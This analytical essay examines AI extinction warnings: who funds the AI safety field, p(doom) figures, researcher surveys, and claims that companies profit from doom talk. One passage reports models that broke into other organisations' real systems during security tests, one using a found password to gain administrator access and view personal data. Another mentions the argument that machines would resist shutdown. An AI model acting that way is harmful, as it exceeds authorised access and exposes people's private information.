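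A few rich donors paid for much of what followed. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund it. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. That is a lot for a young field, but very little compared with the trillions Huang expects the world to spend on AI infrastructure.

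Part of the money goes to fellowships. MATS, one of the best known, pays newcomers to do research for a few months under an established mentor, who may well work at an AI company. The charity 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to enter the field. A young researcher can therefore find her reading, friends, first salary and next employer in one network. If she stopped believing in the danger, she might lose several of these at once. For most people this is probably a stronger pressure than the chance to appear on television.

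Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this network in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). An epistemic culture is the set of habits a group uses to produce knowledge and decide what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that several overlapping communities merged around effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and that four practices hold the merged community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

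The practices reinforce one another. A student reads a forecast that machines will soon surpass people and decides that time is short, and a careers adviser points her towards safety research. She then wins a prize or grant for working on the problem as the community defines it, and the next student reads her paper. In the podcast interview *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argues that the community depends on a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing. She also traces much of that urgency to American fear that China will build AGI first.

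Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder criticism. By building their own institutions outside universities, AI safety researchers escaped academia's "baggage" but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. One such strength is review by strangers with no reason to be kind. Forum members who share a worldview may catch errors in one another's reasoning but miss an assumption they all make.

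The main reply to Ahmed and colleagues is that any new field looks like this from outside. Early climate scientists were also a small circle with a few funders and a sense of urgency. A closed network strengthens a true belief as readily as a false one, so describing the network cannot show whether its belief is true. The description does justify giving agreement within the network less weight than estimates from researchers who never joined, because people who learned the argument from the same forum did not reach it independently.

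Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the community's ideas in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which First Monday also published in 2024. The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their ideas range from remaking the human body with technology to treating influence over the far future as a moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same vision of utopia drives both the race to build AGI and the fear of it. They also argue that engineers should build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything.

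*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out the replies. Safety researchers call the accusation unfair, and some people outside their field agree that it lumps together distinct ideas. The researchers also say that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its early advocates believed. This second reply seems right, because a prediction can be true even if it has bad intellectual origins. The bundle also poorly explains who issues warnings, since it includes both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and Yudkowsky, who wants to forbid it. The argument for building systems that engineers can test is good, but it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics.

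Bristow and colleagues describe another complaint that is more relevant to the warnings. Critics say the people who worry about extinction are mostly highly educated, secular white men from fairly affluent backgrounds, who have little to fear from AI unless it harms everyone. Their background could well affect which dangers they notice first, but it is weaker evidence that they have misjudged the danger they did notice.

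### What p(doom) numbers do

Estimates of p(doom) are hard to compare. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, while others include lesser disasters. Astral Codex Ten, NDTV and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) report the estimates in the table, which differ in almost every respect.

| Speaker | Estimate | Event | Time limit |
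|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | death of all humans | ten years |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | three years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | things going "really, really badly" | none stated |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | "doom" | shortly after AI reaches human level |
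| Daniel Kokotajlo | about 80% | AI kills everyone | none stated |

If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would mean about 1 percent a year and Williams's about 33 percent. The condition on Williams's figure may explain part of the gap, but the two men are very unlikely to have the same future in mind.

Numbers are still useful inside the group. Two researchers who both call the risk "serious" may not notice that one means 2 percent and the other 60 unless they give figures. Colleagues can also tell from a figure where someone stands. They will probably see a researcher who gives 1 percent as a sceptic, and one who gives 95 percent as an ally of Yudkowsky. Because nobody can check the number, researchers can easily adjust it towards their friends' figures, perhaps without noticing. Ceglowski's contest of outlandish ideas would push the figures up, while the wish to seem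 reasonable to other engineers would push them down. There is no good evidence on which pressure is greater.

The public hears these numbers differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares Hubinger giving his figure to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows why people were alarmed, but an aircraft engineer would base such a figure on test results and crash records, and Hubinger has neither. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, says in Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that such predictions are "better understood as prophecies", because every one depends on assumptions that nobody can test. This is a fair reason not to treat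 the numbers as precise.

### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys come close to the confidential evidence that could test the self-importance charge, because researchers gain no fame by filling in a questionnaire. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016, carried out its fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Open Philanthropy has helped to fund AI Impacts, so the group is not an outsider. But it invited researchers based on what they had published, so its sample is much broader than a list of people who issue warnings.

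Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey that AI Impacts emailed to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal) in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The main question on catastrophe asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The average answer was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. AI Impacts also pooled the answers to this question and two variants of it. Of those 1,489 answers, 51 percent put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

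The survey question is broader than Hubinger's claim. It has no time limit, and it counts a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. A respondent who answered 10 percent might therefore think Hubinger much too pessimistic about the next ten years. Even so, the public warnings do not look wildly out of line with researchers' survey answers. Hubinger is probably above the median but well within the normal range, while Kokotajlo's 80 percent is far outside it. The answers date from long before September 2026, so the excitement over Coxon cannot have influenced them.

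The median answer to this question doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the earlier round, which asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same set of questions in October 2023. Researchers had become more worried by 2024, but probably not twice as worried, since the average answer rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a fairly small share of them change their minds. In 2024, only just over half gave an answer of 10 percent or more.

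The low response rate is a more serious problem. About 760 people answered 10 percent or more, which is less than 4 percent of those AI Impacts invited. Those who didn't respond may have held the same views and been busy, or they may have thought the questions silly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Researchers who expect little from AI presumably also fear it less, so if they don't respond, the estimate of the danger will be too high.

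Answers also depend heavily on the wording. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. Because researchers' dates are so inconsistent, their estimates of the chance of extinction deserve caution too.

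An experiment at Harvard University suggests how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event on the subject were asked a version of the same question before it began, and their median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the figure for researchers in 2023. Most people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are already worried about it. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but neither is likely to explain most of the gap.

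Severin Field surveyed 111 experts in 2025 to find out why they disagree about AI risk. He found two groups, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off. The experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with such concepts.

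Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But people may learn the vocabulary because they are already worried. People who know the terms of astrology believe in it more than those who don't, but that is no reason to teach the terms to sceptics. Still, the result suggests that many researchers who dismiss the danger have never come across the main argument for it.

The AI Impacts survey cannot establish that experts without company ties are "just as concerned" as those with them, though Alexander cites it as evidence for this. AI Impacts says that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which it drew its list. A smaller study gives some reason to expect a difference between the two groups. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas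 and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. This disagreement is central to the argument because Hubinger and Coxon fear a system that improves itself.

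In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that because of risks such as hacking or job losses, without expecting extinction.

### The staff who laughed

Some people who have worked at AI companies find the warnings funny. In September 2026 the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, quotes replies including "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". They argued that claims of extinction often rest on very hypothetical scenarios and lack concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new fear was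 exaggerated for the same reason. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

The laughter did not always mean disbelief. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety research company in the summer of 2026, said people joked partly because the warnings were so old, and staff had not suddenly started thinking that AI would kill everyone. He thought the experts' views were more nuanced than the public argument, and pointed to concrete risks such as users getting round a model's safety limits.

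The BBC's report is good evidence against Coxon's broadest claim, that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, because it shows that some of them do not. But the reporter spoke to only a handful of people, so we cannot infer from the report how common that view is. Palisade's interviews similarly show that some of these people do believe it, but not how many. AI Impacts reached too few people at the leading companies to settle the question. The dispute began with a claim about what these companies' staff believe, but nobody outside the companies has good figures on that.

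### What speakers gain and lose

Attention is the easiest gain to see. The Wall Street Journal announced Coxon's resignation in an exclusive, and The Daily Wire, a conservative site, lists TIME, Variety, NBC News and Fox among the outlets that followed it up. Others have gained readers or money for their work. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit after he left OpenAI, and his scenario *AI 2027* (2025) made him one of the field's best-known forecasters. Bengio raised about $30 million in 2025 for LawZero, his nonprofit for safer AI. Christiano's warning came in the same announcement as his new position at OpenAI, though his record would surely have got him such a position without the warning.

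The warnings may help AI companies recruit staff. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, says in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that apocalyptic stories help the laboratories "recruit certain types of folks". This is plausible, since Coxon's interest in AI began with Bostrom's book. If Guerrero-Saade is right, an employee's warnings would benefit the employer even when the employee doesn't intend this.

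Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him shares worth $2 million. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former staff from them, and Altman said the company would never take back shares people had already earned. Kokotajlo's loss was therefore smaller than he had reason to expect. But he had no promise that he would keep the money when he refused to sign, and few people would accept that risk for a reputation they did not yet have. Coxon also gave up shares by leaving before any had vested.

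Promising to give up money is easier than giving it up. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said he would sacrifice his shares for a slightly better chance of human survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic's planned stock market listing made them rich.

Hinton had less at stake when he left Google in May 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He was 75 and had won the Turing Award, so he had little career left to risk and no need of fame. He did risk his reputation for good judgement. Fortune (2026) describes AI at that time as mostly "a story of astonishment", and says that for years people in politics could not warn of extinction without harming their careers.

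People who issue these warnings have been ridiculed from several directions. The Daily Wire mocked Coxon as a junior employee with no impressive technical background, who must have joined Anthropic intending to quit. Zeteo, on the left, followed its list of nine researchers with sarcastic remarks about nearly all of them, and asked whether one bore any personal responsibility for the "mess". In a podcast that Qureshi summarises, a guest who takes an anthropologist's approach to studying AI researchers says "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She says it suggests a pessimist who distrusts technology and never gets anything done. If she is right, engineers who want their peers' admiration would do better to predict abundance.

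Bristow and colleagues note that some researchers who raised AI's present harms also suffered professionally for it, often at companies that now invest in work on the dangers of future AI. Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 is the best-known example. People who warn of extinction therefore cannot claim to be unusually brave, and by 2026 some of them probably had more sympathetic employers than Gebru did.

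The risk of giving a warning also depends on when someone gives it. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. Anyone who spoke out in those years was joining an unpopular side. The researchers who agreed with Coxon within three days of his posts took a smaller risk, because a huge audience was already listening and many colleagues were saying the same. They still took some risk, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that speaking might get him into "(more) trouble".

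What people gain or lose by giving warnings depends on their position. For the staff of advocacy groups, pay, friendships and public role all favour giving warnings, so critics have most reason to suspect bias there. Friends and colleagues may admire company researchers for speaking out, but the researchers' shares and their bosses' goodwill are reasons to keep quiet. Critics who list the benefits of warning seldom consider these reasons for silence. For example, an Anthropic engineer who privately agrees with Coxon can say nothing, keep her salary and shares, and avoid being called a doomer.

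## Do AI companies profit from saying their products could kill everyone?

An Anthropic engineer's shares are a reason to keep quiet only if warnings lower their value, and many critics think warnings raise it. They say that frightening descriptions of AI may convince customers and investors that it is powerful, or that public fear may lead governments to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A company could gain in either way without anyone in it lying.

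### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel's essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), which introduced the word "criti-hype", criticised academics and journalists rather than companies. It described critics who accept a start-up's claim that its product will transform the world, without checking whether the product works, and add that the transformation will be terrible. This gets the critics attention and gives the start-up free publicity. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects this to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning an exaggerated claim about how well Meta can make people buy things. By this reasoning, anyone who warns that Meta controls minds is repeating Zuckerberg's pitch.

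Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea to experts who fear that AI will launch nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips. The idea fits company leaders less well. The critics Vinsel describes advertise a product by accident, and people believe them partly because they have nothing to sell. When Amodei or Altman says that AI may end the world, he is talking about his own company's product, so buyers have reason to discount what he says. Vinsel's idea better fits newspapers that repeat such warnings without checking them.

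Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why investors might still respond. Ordinary hype promises something soon, so investors find out whether it was true. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at no fixed date, so nobody can check it and the excitement can last for years. A vague promise also attracts more kinds of investor than a precise one. He argues that venture capitalists who back projects meant to protect humanity can regard an extreme gamble as a moral duty. His theory, based on statements and documents from leaders in the field, is a plausible account of how fear could attract money, but he did not test whether it had.

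Serazio describes the pitch to customers as a claim that a machine able to end civilisation can certainly handle office email. That doesn't follow, because customers need a program that does what they ask, and the extinction scenarios are about one that doesn't. Investors may reason differently, since they are buying a share of whatever the technology becomes.

### GPT-2, the 2023 statement and Mythos

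In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, and held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times (*AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*) that nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

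OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is poor evidence that AI companies use talk of danger to sell their products. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research group with almost nothing to sell, and the danger it described was fake text, not extinction. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, constantly told colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release, and usually lost to those who put the business first. But OpenAI got attention for the warning and released the model nine months later, which taught the industry that a false alarm does a company little harm.

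The 2023 statement was about extinction itself. It is 22 words long and includes no call for a law, pause or payment, so an executive could sign it without committing his company to anything. Investors were already putting money into AI by then. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI four months earlier, after ChatGPT became a success. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars were invested between March 2023, when Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a moratorium, and the panic of 2026. One would expect this if fear attracts money, but also if ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened researchers at about the same time.

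In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, and that it was too dangerous to release. It gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and started Project Glasswing, a partnership to repair software before attackers could exploit it. Olson noted the announcement's slick video, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing". OpenAI then restricted access to a cybersecurity tool of its own. We can't tell from the restriction alone whether OpenAI had come to share Anthropic's worry or had copied its marketing.

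The warning about hacking may have been good publicity, but it also had some substance. Unlike a forecast of extinction, the claim about Mythos could be partly checked, because a software maker that receives a report of a flaw can see whether the flaw is real. Later events also made the general worry about hacking more credible. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them found a password, used it to gain administrator access and looked at someone's personal information.

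At the Goldman Sachs conference where he attacked Coxon, Huang said that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, "and what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). This explanation works only if the company raising the alarm also sells a remedy. Anthropic did offer help against the attacks that Mythos made possible, but no company sells protection against extinction, so Huang's explanation doesn't cover the extinction warning, which he was most eager to dismiss.

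Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang, who sells chips, was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist. Amodei may likewise be a genuine pessimist, even though his opinions also suit his company.

### Does an alarming message attract buyers?

In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels made violent television more attractive to viewers. One explanation is that people want something more when somebody tries to keep it from them.

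This fits GPT-2 and Mythos quite well, since in both cases a company described something impressive and then withheld it from most people. But it fits extinction warnings badly. A violent film thrills viewers without endangering them, and choosing a film is very different from choosing software for a bank. ChatGPT and Claude are also open to anyone, so they don't have the appeal of something forbidden.

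Olson offers another explanation, that admitting a weakness makes a speaker more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. She traces this to research from the 1940s. Carl Hovland and his colleagues played American soldiers one of two radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. The talk that also mentioned opposing arguments worked better on men who initially disagreed, while the one-sided talk worked better on those who already agreed.

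In a 1999 review of many later experiments, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages were more persuasive when they raised an objection and answered it than when they ignored it. Raising an objection without answering it made most messages less persuasive, although in advertisements it did little harm and made the advertiser more credible. The message that AI is dangerous, and that a careful company should therefore build it, raises an objection and answers it. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence leaves the objection unanswered, so it would be a poor use of this technique.

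The flaws advertisers admit to are also usually small, such as a high price. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that its best-selling trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls such behaviour by AI companies "doom trolling" and thinks it is morally indefensible whether or not they believe what they say. But his comparison also shows how strange this would be as a sales method, because carmakers do not sell trucks this way. One reader replied that the fossil fuel companies knew their products were dangerous and went to great lengths to hide it.

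AI companies' advertisements give little support to the idea that fear sells their products to the public. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Some showed AI organising a book club or helping with a child's fan letter. If warnings of extinction attracted subscribers, the commercials would probably hint at the danger. If the warnings bring in money at all, it is more likely to come from investors.

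Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, both severe critics of the industry, also ask who the pitch is for. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they argue that their allies spend too much effort exposing exaggeration. One habit they object to is calling doom talk advertising. Calling a tool hype means saying it cannot do what its sellers claim, but a tool that works badly can still do a great deal of harm. When the US State Department uses AI to search for foreign students whose speech it dislikes, false matches frighten even more people into silence. Employers can hold down wages with a mediocre substitute for skilled work, just as cheap furniture took customers from better furniture.

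Blix and Glimmer complain that a critic who has proved a sales claim false may believe the work is done. They do not claim that AI is more capable than other critics think. They also observe that forecasts of mass job losses are advertisements to investors and employers but threats to workers. This suggests that warnings of job losses are more likely to help AI companies sell their products than warnings of extinction, since an employer may welcome Amodei's forecasts of job losses but no customer wants everyone to die.

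### Danger as a reason for rules

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the best-known version of the regulatory argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". Before Prohibition in the United States, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it sinful, and bootleggers stood to profit from selling it illegally. Andreessen compares the Baptists to people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers to executives who would profit if governments approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

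The comparison allows for sincerity, so showing that Hinton means what he says doesn't refute it. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accepts that most of the people who warn are sincere, but argues that they and companies such as Anthropic both want a small group of approved people in charge. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he stood to lose from the rules he was attacking.

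Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which is hostile to the AI companies, illustrates the mechanism with Chicago's meatpackers. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of how the packers made meat, and Congress passed an inspection law within months. The biggest packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it reopened European markets to American meat. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay, and got taxpayers to keep paying for the inspectors. Smaller competitors now had to meet the federal requirements too. But the public also got inspected meat, so a rule that helps large firms isn't necessarily a bad one.

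In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, extended the charge to OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). He thinks both companies are now large enough to encourage regulation, shape it and so prevent competition.

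In *The Resurgent Doomers*, Erickson says Anthropic is burning cash and wants Washington to stop its competitors from advancing before open models from Meta catch up. The claim about cash is misleading. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion of it in cash and short-term investments.

The laws are a better test than the accusations. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cited this threshold in his reply to Sacks. The meatpackers' small rivals had no such exemption. SB 53 may still favour the leaders slightly, because a growing company that crosses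 the threshold must take on work that they have already done. But a company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support a law that spares them its heaviest duties.

OpenAI's record fits the theory even less well. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values* quotes the complaint that OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more. TIME reported in 2023 that the company had privately urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. This looks hypocritical, but a company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would do the opposite.

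By September 2026 OpenAI had changed its position. Malone News reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills in an essay that ended with a section headed "Use the window". The phrase sounds opportunistic, but campaigners for any cause try to pass laws while the public is paying attention.

AI companies have long asked Congress to override state laws on AI. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft by two members of the House of Representatives that would turn the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and make them easier to enforce. In exchange, it would override many other state AI laws. Small firms would also benefit from not having to follow fifty sets of rules, so the bargain looks more like a benefit to the whole industry than a way to protect its largest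 members from competition.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) treats as regulatory capture. Under these principles, the government could block the release, and even the training, of a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) if it judged the risk unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work within the companies, and the law would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zvi concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that such self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan. If so, the limit would restrict Anthropic too, but a slowdown that applies to every company tends to keep the leader ahead.

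Hot Air's more specific complaint is that the auditing institutions Anthropic would rely on belong to a web of its investors, founders, friends and relatives, and to the effective altruist movement. This worry is reasonable because the network of donors and fellowships around AI safety is small. Legislators could largely address it by barring auditors who have financial or family ties to the companies they inspect. It would be informative to see whether Anthropic supported such a ban. A 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

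Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a rival theory, that AI companies call for a slower pace to escape a spending race nobody can win. Existing contracts make that escape hard. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and that it cannot cancel most of the deals. A slowdown might save the companies from signing more contracts, but they would still have to pay for the existing ones, probably with less revenue.

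### Scott Alexander's three answers

In October 2026 Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten to all of these theories, which he described as alleging a conspiracy to raise the companies' share prices. He called them "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

Alexander argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as concerned as those who have them. The surveys cannot establish that, but they show that many academics are worried, which refutes the idea that the companies invented the fear. It doesn't refute Andreessen's version, in which self-interested "bootleggers" profit from a fear that sincere "Baptists" already held. Alexander also remarks that LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. People with a financial interest in AI can evidently be unworried as well as worried.

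His next reason is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He quotes early statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk, and adds a story from inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei, then an employee there, said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate so that they would not neglect safety in a race. Amodei brought in Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to executives that OpenAI might build a coalition of laboratories and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money and win.

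If talk of danger had been a commercial trick, Brockman should have been its strongest supporter. The story depends on Hedley's memory, and Hedley sided with Amodei. Still, it is better evidence about motive than any public statement, because it concerns what people said in private when money was at stake.

One of Alexander's quotations, however, supports the critics. When Altman gave his warning in 2015, he added that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he presumably counted himself among the good guys. He may have believed everything he said, but he already wanted rules that favour the right developers, which is what critics mean by capture.

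Alexander's last reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", though companies do sometimes carry out foolish plans. Zvi gives Alexander some support in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, where he writes that AI companies discourage their current staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes, especially at Anthropic, by withholding permission. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably let its most frightened employees speak. This is good evidence against companies using their staff to spread fear, but weaker evidence against a company that wants only its chief executive to give the warnings. A company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to be careful about what employees say.

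All three answers work best against the claim that the warnings are a deliberate plot. Serazio makes a more modest claim, that a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product, "intentional or not". An executive might start warning because he is afraid, notice that journalists and investors listen, and then keep giving the same warning for both reasons. Showing that he was sincere in 2013 does not rule this out. But a critic who falls back on Serazio's claim gives up the accusation of bad faith. If the companies would profit whatever their leaders intended, we can infer very little from the profit about why they warn.

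### What investors and internal records could show

*Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that predictions of disaster impress potential investors. Evidence from investors' behaviour so far is mixed. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development and Musk and Altman agreed, AI-linked shares fell around the world. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reported that the Philadelphia index of chip companies was down 6 percent and that SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, had lost as much as 13.2 percent. Altman ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026, citing safety.

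These falls show that alarm doesn't raise the share price of every company connected with AI. They don't show how alarm affects the companies that raise it, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time. The analysts whom The Straits Times quoted worried that a slowdown would cut spending, which would hurt Nvidia whether or not it helped Anthropic. Investors could also dislike a proposal to slow down but be impressed by the danger that prompted it.

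Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, is more useful because companies and their directors can be sued for misleading investors in such a document. The State of AI argues that existential risk had until then been an unusually safe subject for Anthropic to discuss, and one that set it apart from its rivals. This differs from the advertising Serazio describes because the warning promotes the company's carefulness rather than the machine's power. Discussing the subject in a prospectus is somewhat riskier. Before the prospectus came out, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would word the warning.

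Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the section lists Amodei's reputation as a risk.

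The length of Anthropic's risk disclosure is less significant than it seems. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Lawyers have good reason to include everything, since an investor who loses money can sue over a danger the company left out.

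The tone is more revealing, because Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company. Zvi found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot". If talk of extinction impressed investors, Anthropic had good reason to emphasize it here. It also told them that a serious accident with anyone's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. The founders' letter does still pitch Anthropic as a careful company that offers a way to gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. But by October investors had been reading extensively about extinction risk for weeks, and Anthropic may have seen no need to repeat the warning.

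Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air. Two months of headlines about extinction evidently did not prevent such a high valuation, but nobody knows what it would have been without them. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' interests against humanity's long-term benefit.

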